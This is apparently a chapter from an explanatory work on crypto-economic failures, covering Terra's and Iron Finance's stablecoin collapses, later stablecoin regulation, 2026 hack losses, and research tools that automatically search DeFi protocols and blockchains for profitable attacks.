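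Iron Finance had issued a second version of IRON on another blockchain, with the same code and a token called STEEL in place of TITAN. STEEL fell less sharply than TITAN, and that version of IRON kept its peg. Adams and Ibert therefore doubt that a general loss of confidence in the design caused the run, and put more weight on TITAN's bubble and the first large sales. The comparison also fits the theory that such a design has more than one equilibrium, since the peg held in one market and failed in the other under identical rules. However, the comparison covers only one pair of coins, and STEEL had not gone through the same bubble.

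### Anchor and its 19.5% interest

Terra grew much larger, mainly because of a lending service called Anchor. UST holders could earn 19.5% a year on deposits there, while the main lending services on Ethereum paid 2% to 3% on stablecoins. To find out where the interest came from, Liu and colleagues rebuilt account balances from 228 million Terra transactions between October 2020 and May 2022. They added records from Ethereum and trading data from 19 exchanges.

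An ordinary lending service pays its depositors from what borrowers pay. Anchor's borrowers, after the rewards they received, always paid less than its depositors earned. Many people exploited the gap by borrowing UST from Anchor and depositing it back, and the share of these loans in Anchor's total lending varied between 20% and 60%. Terraform and its affiliated foundation covered the shortfall, adding $71 million to Anchor's reserve in July 2021 and another $510 million in February 2022. They raised both sums by swapping LUNA for new UST. By April 2022 the subsidies came to $6 million a day, enough to use up $510 million in less than three months.

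Start-ups often sell at a loss to attract customers, hoping that the network will later support itself. Liu and colleagues found little sign that Terra was becoming self-supporting. Most people who ever used Anchor did so on their first day and made little use of other services. Anchor accounted for 46% of all UST transaction volume, and just before the crash it held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion UST in existence.

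UST's supply grew mainly because its issuer, Terraform, created more coins, and the high interest gave people a reason to hold them. In theory, traders create new UST through arbitrage, swapping LUNA for it when its price rises above a dollar. In the months before the crash, however, UST was usually no more than half a cent above a dollar, less than the swap fee of about 1%, so ordinary traders had nothing to gain. Twenty-six addresses did 90% of the swapping, and Terraform controlled all but two of them.

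Anchor's governance made the subsidy hard to cut. Anchor had its own token, whose holders voted on the interest rate and earned more as deposits grew. The risk that Anchor would bring down the whole system fell mostly on people who held LUNA and UST. In March 2022 the voters approved cutting the rate by at most 1.5 percentage points a month, starting on 1 May.

### The hidden rescue of May 2021

UST had already lost its peg a year earlier. On 19 May 2021 China announced a crackdown on cryptocurrencies, and LUNA fell from $16 to $4. LUNA's total market value dropped close to that of the roughly 2 billion UST then outstanding. Depositors began withdrawing from Anchor, and the price of UST fell by about 10%. By the end of the month it was back near a dollar.

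Terraform presented the recovery as proof that the design worked, but Liu and colleagues found that ordinary arbitrage had done little to restore the peg. Terraform itself made nearly all the swaps of UST into LUNA, and presumably kept the LUNA instead of selling it. Four addresses also bought 135 million UST on Curve, an exchange on Ethereum, while other investors were selling.

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Terraform, alleging that it had arranged a secret rescue. According to the SEC, the trading firm Jump bought more than 62 million UST between 23 and 27 May 2021, and Terraform rewarded it with tokens at a heavily discounted $0.40 each. Kwon later admitted in court that he had misled investors by concealing a trading firm's role in the recovery.

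The rescue was affordable because UST was still small, and it worked partly because it was secret. Holders who thought arbitrage alone had restored the peg had good reason to stay the next time it broke. Liu and colleagues found that older accounts lost more than newer ones in 2022, even after controlling for account size and trading experience. They suggest that the first recovery might have reassured owners of older accounts, though loyalty to the project could also explain the pattern.

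### Seven days in May 2022

LUNA reached $119 in early April 2022 and then fell with the rest of the market. Depositors were already leaving Anchor faster, and fewer new ones were arriving. On 7 May two addresses withdrew 375 million UST from Anchor (Liu and colleagues also give 400 million). The first address sent 45 million to the exchange Binance at about 5 a.m. UTC. The second moved 175 million to Ethereum around noon but did not sell it yet.

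At 21:44 Terraform withdrew 150 million UST from a trading pool on Curve to prepare for a new pool. Four minutes later, the first address took another 85 million UST out of Anchor and sold it all on Curve in one transaction. UST fell by 0.8%. Other large holders followed, including the second address, which sold 150 million, and the discount reached 2.5%. Terraform's trading programs then narrowed the discount to 0.5%.

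Terraform had set up a foundation in January 2022 to build outside reserves, and the foundation held about 80,000 bitcoins on the eve of the run. Terraform and the foundation spent around $2.5 billion defending the peg, and UST stayed close to a dollar until the evening of 9 May. Withdrawals then accelerated, and UST dropped to $0.75 at about the time LUNA's total market value fell to that of the outstanding UST.

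This crossing point need not have mattered. If LUNA's price already reflected future dilution, its market value was V − U, so when that equalled U, the whole system was worth twice what UST holders were owed. But many traders ignored UST when valuing LUNA and took its market value to be all of V. When the two lines met on a chart, they thought the backing had run out. Even a mistaken signal can start a run if everyone can see it and expects others to react.

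Holders could exit UST by selling it on an exchange or swapping it for LUNA. Between 7 and 13 May they swapped 7.42 billion UST, worth $4.65 billion at market prices, or about 63 cents each. Arbitrage was meant to keep UST near a dollar, but the swap fee rose almost in step with the discount, and LUNA could lose much of its value before a trader sold it. Cho, in *A Token Economics Explanation for the De-Pegging of the Algorithmic Stablecoin*, likewise found that the price of UST followed what people could get by swapping it and selling the LUNA, which was less than the promised dollar.

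Few Anchor depositors used the swap. At most 700 million of their 12 billion UST went through it, and most of the other UST they withdrew went to exchanges. Alameda Research, a trading firm closely linked to the exchange FTX, swapped the most of any depositor. Its access to FTX probably made it easier to sell the LUNA quickly.

The swaps increased the supply of LUNA from less than 1 billion to 5.89 trillion coins between 11 and 13 May, and its price fell to a tiny fraction of a cent. New LUNA also carried votes, so someone could have bought control of the blockchain cheaply. Terraform swapped large amounts of its own UST for LUNA to keep its majority. By the end of 13 May, conversion had stopped and UST was below 20 cents.

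Everyone could follow the run on the blockchain, but not everyone benefited from this. Liu and colleagues calculated the losses of individual depositors, leaving out exchanges and other intermediaries:

| UST deposited before the run | Average loss |
|---|---|
| More than 10 million | 26% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 32% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 60% |
| Less than 1,000 | 76% |

By the end of 12 May, the largest depositors had withdrawn almost everything from Anchor, while those with 1,000 to 10,000 UST, who started leaving nearly two days later, still had about half their money there. The smallest kept adding deposits until 10 May, perhaps because they thought UST was a bargain at 75 cents. Among accounts of similar size, those that had used several exchanges or moved coins between blockchains lost less. Public data mainly helped people with the time and skill to act on it, and let them react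 to one another within minutes.

### An attack or a run

Some people blamed the collapse on a deliberate attack, usually described as a trader betting against Terra, selling enough UST to break the peg and profiting from the panic. The timing on 7 May hints at an attack, since one large seller acted four minutes after Terraform took coins out of the pool.

Liu and colleagues consider manipulation by a single outside party unlikely. Terraform had removed only UST from the pool, which left just as many of the other stablecoins for sellers to withdraw and, if anything, supported UST's price. The second large address had moved its coins to Ethereum hours earlier but sold only after others had begun, which looks more like preparing to leave than leading an attack. Other large depositors had been leaving Anchor since midday, and departures had been rising since April. The near-collapse of 2021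 had also come when LUNA's market value fell close to UST's.

Despite this evidence, someone may have bet against the coin, because blockchain records identify few account owners and a trader could have placed bets elsewhere. But the two addresses withdrew only about 2% of all UST, and a sound peg should survive a sale of that size, whatever the seller's motive. Economists have long used models of fixed exchange rates in which a currency can survive until speculators expect one another to attack it. In such a model, the same collapse can involve both a deliberate first sale and a run by worried holders.

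### The case for reserves and limits

Defenders of algorithmic stablecoins can argue that Terra's collapse shows only that a reckless version fails. Terra paid people far too much to hold UST, let the supply grow sevenfold in about half a year, and started building reserves late. A more careful issuer could limit the supply or hold more outside assets.

Iron Finance partly supports the argument, because its holders could still redeem their coins for 74 cents after TITAN had become worthless. *Money Creation in Decentralized Finance*, a model by Li and Mayer, finds that an issuer with large excess reserves can enter a virtuous circle in which a stable price attracts users, whose fees build up the reserves. Terra's reserves were much smaller. The $2.5 billion spent on defending the peg equalled about 14% of the outstanding UST.

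It is hard to say how much would have been enough, because the value of the issuer's own token is an unreliable measure. On 7 May, LUNA was still worth about $4 billion more than all the UST. If we put those market values and the 14% reserve into the formula of d'Avernas and colleagues, the peg should have survived a 58% fall in demand. The formula assumes that the value of the issuer's token falls only in proportion to demand for the stablecoin. LUNA fell much faster, because much of its value came from speculators who expected UST to keep growing.

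A limit on supply has the same problem. Suppose the protocol stops issuing UST whenever LUNA's total value is less than three times that of UST. LUNA lost three quarters of its value in May 2021, and a fall of that size would take it from three times the value of UST to 0.75 times. A stricter limit would help, but the issuer earns money by creating coins and so has a reason to relax it. Terra's voters had already raised the daily swap limit several times.

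Limiting conversions instead would slow the dilution of LUNA, but then holders could not count on getting a dollar for each coin. Terra's swap fees involved the same trade-off. *How Algorithmic Stablecoins Fail* (Kurovskiy and Rostova, 2023) argues that flaws in the coin's design hindered its stabilisation. But removing the fees would have made the oracle easier to manipulate and let holders create new LUNA even faster.

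One can also defend algorithmic stablecoins while accepting that early holders are paid with the money of later ones. In *Rational Ponzi Game in Algorithmic Stablecoin*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that this harms nobody if new buyers always arrive. They find that designs with two coins are unlikely to keep attracting buyers, because both coins fall together in a panic. They are more hopeful about Ampleforth, which changes the number of coins in every wallet in response to the price. Someone with 100 coins has 110 after a day on which the price was 10% above its target. Ampleforth has no second coin to collapse, but the value of a person's savings still rises and falls with demand, so it offers little of the stability people want from a stablecoin.

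Full reserves would largely solve dilution but make the second coin almost unnecessary. VoxEU's *Algorithmic stablecoins and devaluation risk* describes a trilemma in which a design can achieve only two of three aims: a stable price, decentralisation and efficient use of capital. DAI gives up efficiency by requiring collateral worth more than the coins it issues. Algorithmic coins use less collateral, which leaves them open to speculative attack. Partial reserves are a compromise, and the evidence from Iron suggests that they limit losses more reliably than they prevent runs.

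### Kwon's sentence and the new laws

In April 2024 a New York jury found Terraform and Kwon liable for civil fraud in the SEC's case. Kwon pleaded guilty to conspiracy and wire fraud in August 2025, and a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that December. Unlike in the case of the brothers who exploited Ethereum's block relay, prosecutors could point to false statements that investors had relied on. Building a fragile peg was not in itself the crime. The sentence may discourage other founders from hiding a rescue, but it does not stop holders from running on a coin whose risks are fully disclosed.

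The European Union's rules for stablecoins, part of its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, took effect in June 2024. The issuer of a coin tied to a single official currency must be a bank or a licensed electronic money institution, and it must redeem the coin at face value on demand. The rules apply even if the coin is called algorithmic. An issuer that could offer only its own newly created token in return would not comply.

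In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers of payment stablecoins to hold at least a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins. It also forbids them to pay interest just for holding the coins. These rules apply from January 2027 at the latest. An earlier bill in the House of Representatives would have imposed a two-year ban on new coins backed by their creator's own tokens. The final act instead requires the Treasury to study such coins.

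Both laws are easier to enforce against a company that regulators can find than against a stablecoin whose developers are anonymous and whose software nobody operates. Exchanges that want to keep their licences still have reason not to list such coins.

### Stablecoins after Terra

The market had largely abandoned Terra's design before these laws could have much effect. In their survey *SoK*, Ling, Du and colleagues (2025) examined 95 operating stablecoins with market values above $10 million and found that all were fully collateralised, at least on paper. The survey excluded failed projects, so it doesn't show how often each design fails. Frax, which pioneered the partly backed model that Iron Finance copied, decided in 2023 to move to full backing.

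High interest, however, has returned in other forms. More than half of the coins in the survey offered some kind of yield, and most of those paid more than US government debt. According to the survey, issuers who compete on yield take risks that conflict with keeping the price stable.

One of the largest newer coins is Ethena's USDe. Its issuer holds crypto assets and uses futures contracts to bet against them, so a loss on one side is matched by a gain on the other. It also earns money when other traders pay to hold the opposite bets. This backing does not depend on confidence in a token that Ethena created, which is an improvement on LUNA. But the hedge depends on working exchanges and counterparties that can pay. During the crash of 10 October 2025, USDe briefly traded at about 65 cents on Binance, although it stayed close to a dollar on other large markets. A month later, xUSD, a smaller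 coin that promised a high yield, lost most of its value after its issuer, Stream Finance, reported that an outside manager had lost about $93 million.

Even conventional reserves can fail to prevent a run. In March 2023 the issuer of USDC could not reach $3.3 billion that it kept at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. *In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) traces how USDC lost its peg and passed the stress on to DAI and other coins through contracts that exchanged them for USDC at fixed rates. The inaccessible money was only about 8% of USDC's reserves, and the coin recovered within days once the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. UST holders had no comparable assets to wait for, since every conversion of UST into LUNA made LUNA worth less.

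## Searching for attacks before someone profits from them

Critics had explained the weakness of algorithmic stablecoins years before Terra collapsed, and more than a decade before the dispute over Ukraine's minerals, Buterin described how a large token holder could sway an oracle. Each warning came from someone studying one design closely. Researchers have also built programs that search for profitable deviations, so that designers can repair a protocol before anyone exploits it. How many losses these programs can prevent depends partly on what causes them.

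### Rules, code and keys

Users can lose money because a protocol's rules reward harmful behaviour, as when MakerDAO's auctions gave ether to people who bid almost nothing. They can also lose it because faulty code does something its developers did not intend, or because a thief takes over the keys that authorise payments or the computers that use those keys.

Most of the money stolen in 2026 falls under this last heading. Immunefi, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report bugs, counted $8.84 billion of losses in 377 incidents up to the end of November, according to Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026). Breaches of infrastructure and private keys made up $7.3 billion of this. A single theft in October, of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, dominates the count:

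| Losses from January to November 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Binance theft | $6.3 billion | 71% |
| Other breaches of infrastructure and keys | $1.0 billion | 11% |
| Everything else | $1.5 billion | 17% |

No change to a blockchain's incentives would have prevented the Binance hack. Binance suspects that the hackers got in through a software engineer's laptop, according to *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026). The keys never left the company. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that Binance's own systems signed the transfers the hackers had written.

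Without the Binance theft, such breaches would make up only about 40% of the losses. The remaining $1.5 billion presumably includes losses from both faulty code and flawed rules, but the published figures do not separate them. Attackers took about $24 million in the four governance takeovers of 2026, less than 2% of that amount. The breakdown for 2025 is even rougher. The exchange Bybit lost $1.5 billion that February, and the FBI blamed the same North Korean group that analysts now blame for the Binance theft. If total losses nearly tripled in 2026, Bybit's loss was about half of the 2025 total.

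All these figures are uncertain. For the third quarter of 2026, one count put losses at $1.28 billion in 268 incidents and another at $1.18 billion in 107, according to EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026). Counts of thefts also understate the harm done by bad rules. Terra's collapse erased more than five times Immunefi's total for 2026, even though its conversion contract worked as designed.

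It can be hard to tell a flawed rule from faulty code. In February 2020 an attacker used flash loans to attack bZx, a lending and trading service that relied on prices from the decentralised exchange Uniswap. Babel, Daian and colleagues discuss the case in *Clockwork Finance* (2021). The loss looks like a programming mistake because bZx could have checked those prices in its own code. Relying on them was also a design flaw, because a contract cannot detect in the middle of a transaction whether someone has just manipulated an outside price.

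Ordinary bug finders look for known kinds of programming error, so they can pass a contract that correctly implements a bad rule. *An Automated Analyzer for Financial Security of Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2022) describes a program that automatically generates financial requirements for a contract and then checks whether the contract meets them. The program found 13 exploitable contracts, 10 of which other automated tools had apparently missed.

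### Training an attacker

Sapirshtein and colleagues could compute the best selfish-mining strategy because they assumed everyone else was honest. With two selfish miners, each has to guess how many blocks the other is hiding and keeps adapting to the other. There are then too many situations for exact methods to handle.

*SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) instead uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. A designer writes a simulation of the protocol, lists what an attacker can see and do, and chooses how many participants act strategically. The program then runs the simulation many times and shifts towards moves that earned more. For Bitcoin, the network receives only a short summary of the situation, which includes the lengths of the competing branches.

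The researchers first tested the method on a problem with a known answer, in which there is one strategic miner and half of the honest miners build on the strategic miner's branch when two branches tie. The program learned to mine honestly when it had less than a quarter of the mining power. When it had more, it earned within 1% of the best possible reward.

In Hou and colleagues' first experiments with several strategic miners, a strategic miner with 20% of the mining power earned slightly less than an honest one, and copying the honest strategy did not help. The cause was the simulation's timing, which let attackers see the honest miner's move before choosing their own. Researchers usually treat this as the worst case for security, but having to move second was a disadvantage when there were several attackers. Hou and colleagues changed the timing so that attackers could still react to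 a new block but could also imitate an honest miner exactly.

In the corrected simulation, the best strategy for a lone attacker was no longer an equilibrium, because a second attacker could learn to do better against it. With three strategic miners, none earned more than they would have by mining honestly, even though the training gave them a bonus for withholding blocks. In one run, where each had about 17% of the mining power, a miner who tried to force more ties immediately lost income and soon returned to honest mining.

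Competition between attackers might therefore help explain why selfish mining is rare. Hou and colleagues say their experiments suggest this but do not prove it, since a program that finds no profitable attack may have failed to learn one. The result is also little reassurance for a network like Monero in 2025, because Qubic was the only pool known to be withholding blocks.

SquirRL's most original discovery concerned Casper, the voting system that Ethereum then planned to run on top of proof of work. Earlier research had shown that honest voting was an equilibrium for validators with less than a third of the votes. Hou and colleagues let one participant both mine and vote in a simplified version, and the program learned the following attack:

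1. The attacker secretly mines a branch containing two checkpoints.
2. When the honest miners publish a competing checkpoint, he releases his first one, and voting begins on both.
3. He waits until the honest checkpoint has nearly a third of the votes, then releases his second. His branch is now longer, so the rules tell the remaining voters to support it.
4. His first checkpoint gets its two thirds, and the protocol penalises everyone who voted for the honest one.

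This raised the attacker's share of the voting rewards by up to 30%. Because the measure is relative, part of that gain comes from others' losses. But honest validators who keep losing money may leave, which would increase the attacker's share of the votes. The earlier proof didn't cover this attack because it considered only voting, and the attack combines voting with mining. Ethereum has had no miners since the merge, so the attack no longer applies in this form.

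### Trades that end where they began

Selfish mining takes weeks to become profitable, but an attack on a trading or lending contract can fit into one transaction. *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2021) presents two programs, both called DeFiPoser, that search Ethereum for such transactions.

The simpler program looks for arbitrage, a chain of trades that returns to the original coin with a profit. Suppose 1 ETH buys 400 DAI, each DAI buys 0.025 units of a third coin, and each unit of that coin buys 0.102 ETH. The product of the three prices is 1.02, so a small trade around the circle gains 2%. The program draws each coin as a point and each market as an arrow, and gives every arrow the weight

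w = −log(price).

A circle of trades is profitable when its weights add up to less than zero, and here they add up to about −0.02. A standard algorithm finds such circles quickly. A second search then works out how much to trade, because a large order moves the prices against the trader.

The other program handles more complicated sequences, such as borrowing from one service to influence a price at another. It translates the contracts into logical formulas and uses a theorem prover to determine whether any amounts would leave the trader richer. The researchers use rules of thumb to discard most sequences in advance, since there are far too many to check.

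Both programs ran on 150 days of Ethereum's history, with 96 possible actions and 25 coins. The arbitrage program would have earned about 191 ETH a week, then worth $77,000, and the other about 72 ETH. Each needed about six seconds per block, less than half the time between blocks. With flash loans, the trades required 0.4 ETH of the trader's own money.

The theorem prover also found the bZx attack, worth about $480,000. The opportunity had been open for 69 days before the attacker took it, so a defender with the same program could have noticed it first. However, the researchers already knew about the attack when they found it this way. They also favoured speed over completeness and do not claim to find the best strategies.

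A flaw in a small trading contract could endanger other users' payments, because a profitable enough trade can give miners a reason to rewrite the blockchain. Zhou and colleagues calculated that under proof of work, a miner with a tenth of Ethereum's mining power would gain by trying to replace a block to capture a trade worth more than four times the block reward. Their programs found trades worth up to 874 times the reward.

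### Proving an upper limit

A search can show that an attack exists, but a designer would like to know that none exists above a certain size. *Clockwork Finance* describes a framework for proving such limits by calculating the most MEV a block producer could extract. Contracts combine securely if adding one to a system does not significantly raise this maximum.

One example is a contract that takes bets on a Uniswap pool. A bettor deposits 100 ETH and gets back 200 if the pool ever holds more ETH than units of another token. Suppose the pool holds 900 ETH and 1,000 tokens. Some users are waiting to sell it 150 ETH, and others want to buy about the same amount. In a mixed order, these trades largely cancel out. But a block producer can place the bet, put all the sellers first and collect when the pool holds 1,050 ETH and 857 tokens. The buyers then bring the pool back to roughly where it began.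 If only 30 ETH were available to sell, no order of trades could win the bet. Whether the two contracts are safe together therefore depends on the trades waiting at the time.

To test a combination, a user supplies models of the contracts, the waiting transactions and a claim such as "nobody can extract anything". The framework returns either a proof of the claim or a sequence of transactions that breaks it. The models leave out conditions that would make some transactions fail, which simplifies the proofs but produces false alarms. The framework removes the false alarms by replaying each supposed attack on a copy of the blockchain.

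The researchers also modelled a vote that someone can win with borrowed tokens. Let x be the number of tokens available through a flash loan, y the votes in favour and z the votes against. The software worked out that the attack succeeds when

x > z − y.

With 20 million votes in favour and 60 million against, borrowing just over 40 million votes is enough to pass the proposal. Beanstalk's designers could have worked out this condition by hand, but software can check it whenever the votes or the supply of loans changes.

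The main obstacle is the number of possible orders. Nine transactions can go into a block in 362,880 orders, and eleven in almost 40 million. The search covered every order for blocks with up to nine relevant transactions, but only a random sample of 400,000 orders for larger blocks, so it could miss the maximum in those. Most blocks at the time had few enough relevant transactions for every order to be checked.

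An estimate based on a sample of blocks put the value open to extraction on three exchanges in 2021 at about $56 million a month. This is how much more users who might bribe a block producer would gain from the best transaction order than from the worst, so it measures opportunity, not money anyone took. In one of the largest arbitrage trades between two exchanges, a trader made 76 ETH, while the framework found that 123 ETH had been available.

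### Testing a lender against a crash

The same methods can show what would happen if a lender changed its rules. Babel and colleagues used them to study what MakerDAO would have risked by taking its prices from Uniswap instead of its own oracle. A block producer could then have ordered trades to push down the price of a borrower's collateral, triggered a liquidation and bought the collateral cheaply. They examined the loans closest to liquidation and found $542,827 of possible profit in the 20 blocks with the largest liquidations. MakerDAO never made this change, but the researchers counted more than 60 projects with similar arrangements.

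A test like this calculates only what one block producer could do with transactions already waiting, so it requires no guess about how people behave in a panic. A crash is harder to simulate. Qin and colleagues could calculate how much of MakerDAO's collateral another crash would put on sale, but not who would buy it. A simulation run before March 2020 could have reproduced the fall in price and still shown the auctions to be safe, if it assumed that several bidders would always be able to act. To predict the zero bids, it would have needed to include a congested network, a shortage of DAI and bidders who noticed that their rivals had stopped bidding, and anyone who thought to include all of these would already have discovered part of the flaw.

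### AI agents and faulty code

AI agents now help people search for coding errors. In 2026 a group of them helped find a fault in the software that carries messages between Ethereum's validators, and human researchers then verified it (Smith, 2026, *Ethereum Gossipsub Bug Reveals Security Risks Beyond Consensus*). An invalid message could crash a validator's software even though the protocol's rules would have rejected it. This was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Ethereum's incentives, but it could have undermined them. The proof by Budish and colleagues that a protocol can punish only the guilty assumes that honest validators stay online, and an attacker who can crash their computers can make that assumption false.

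Immunefi also reported that researchers, with help from AI, found 37 critical bugs in November 2026. That is close to the year's average of 34 loss incidents a month, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because some of the incidents were key thefts, and one unreported bug can cost more than dozens of repaired ones would have.

It is unclear whether such tools help defenders as much as attackers. *Clockwork Finance* lists designers, traders and miners as possible users of its framework. Defenders can search for flaws before a contract goes live, when they are easy to fix. Afterwards, anyone can run the same search on public code, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Old contracts are the most exposed, since often nobody is left to repair them. The thief who robbed an old contract belonging to Black Thursday's most successful bidder had more than six years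 to look for its flaw. The rise in total losses doesn't settle the question, because so much of it came from an attack through one laptop.

Searching for incentive flaws requires specifying who takes part, what they can do and what they might gain, as well as reading the code. Hou and colleagues expected building the simulation to be most of the work in using SquirRL. AI agents could do much of that work, but the results would still depend on whether the simulation included the right participants and motives.

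### Why no search is complete

A proof that honesty pays covers a particular set of actions, A, and a particular payoff, u. It establishes that

u(a) ≤ u(honest) for every action a in A.

If someone later deploys a new contract, the set of possible actions grows from A to A′, which can raise an attacker's maximum profit but cannot lower it. The original proof is still correct for A, but it doesn't cover the actions that the new contract makes possible.

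This happens even with a framework as general as the one in *Clockwork Finance*. Its definitions allow a block producer to insert any transaction, including one that creates a new contract, but in practice the user has to supply templates for the inserted transactions. The researchers acknowledge that an upper limit may therefore be too low. They also point out that a contract's security can depend on other contracts deployed much later, which puts it partly outside the developer's control. An attacker can even create a contract to undermine an earlier one, such as a contract that pays block producers to favour certain orders.

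Outside markets change u instead of A. A short seller's profit, for example, depends on how large a bet other traders will accept, which no protocol can observe. An analyst can add an outside gain to the model, but that gain has no natural maximum.

Roughgarden adds that designers cannot treat one layer of a blockchain in isolation, and that researchers have not agreed on what counts as MEV. Two teams could therefore both prove a protocol secure but mean different things by "secure".

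Some guarantees avoid these problems because they do not depend on motives. Casper's accountable safety, for example, holds in ordinary voting regardless of what anyone pays the validators or what contracts exist. But whether the threat of losing their stake deters validators from attacking still depends on what they could gain.

### Launching without complete foresight

Many developers would reply that they don't need to foresee every attack if they can limit the damage. They can pay bounties to people who report flaws, open a protocol gradually, cap the money it holds and stop it in an emergency. These measures reinforce one another. Suppose a flaw puts V dollars at risk and defenders can freeze or recover a share h of whatever a thief takes. Someone who cares only about money and does not fear arrest will report the flaw for a bounty B if

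B ≥ (1 − h)V.

If a cap limits V to $1 million and defenders can recover half, a bounty of $500,000 is enough. With $100 million in the contract and the same recovery rate, the bounty would have to be $50 million. Fear of prison lowers the necessary sum, but a project that relies on bounties should still keep V small until many people have examined its code.

The Binance theft gives some idea of what h might be. Donnelly reports that $2.84 billion, or 44%, was frozen, even though most of the money had left within about twenty minutes. The attacker still held $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze. Freezing works only on coins with an issuer who can block them, such as dollar-backed stablecoins, and bitcoin and similar coins have no such issuer.

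Volunteers can also raise h. The Security Alliance (SEAL) runs a round-the-clock emergency line, and blockchain projects can authorise its contributors in advance to intervene during an attack. *Security Alliance's latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026) reports that they worked on 85 cases involving over $38 million of losses in one week of November 2026. Yet three other SEAL initiatives, which together sought $370,000, had raised only $206 after about two months. Donations rose to about $47,000 after a contributor complained publicly. This is itself an incentive problem, because every blockchain project benefits from shared protection and can hope that others will pay for it. SEAL also has regular sponsors, so these donations are only part of its support.

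The argument for limiting damage is strongest for coding errors, which can show up while a contract still holds little money. But flawed rules may cause no trouble until a system is large or under stress. MakerDAO's ether auctions nearly always covered the debt in the months before Black Thursday, so a gradual launch in a calm market would have been falsely reassuring. Terra had a daily limit on swaps, but its voters raised it as the system grew.

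Emergency halts also require someone with the power to stop a system that is supposed to run without anyone in charge. They affect bystanders too, as Neutron's neighbours found. A halt can stop a thief who is emptying a contract, but it may make a run on a stablecoin worse. Iron Finance suspended redemptions when holders were already rushing to leave. Holders of the next stablecoin that can be halted have a reason to leave even sooner if they expect a halt.
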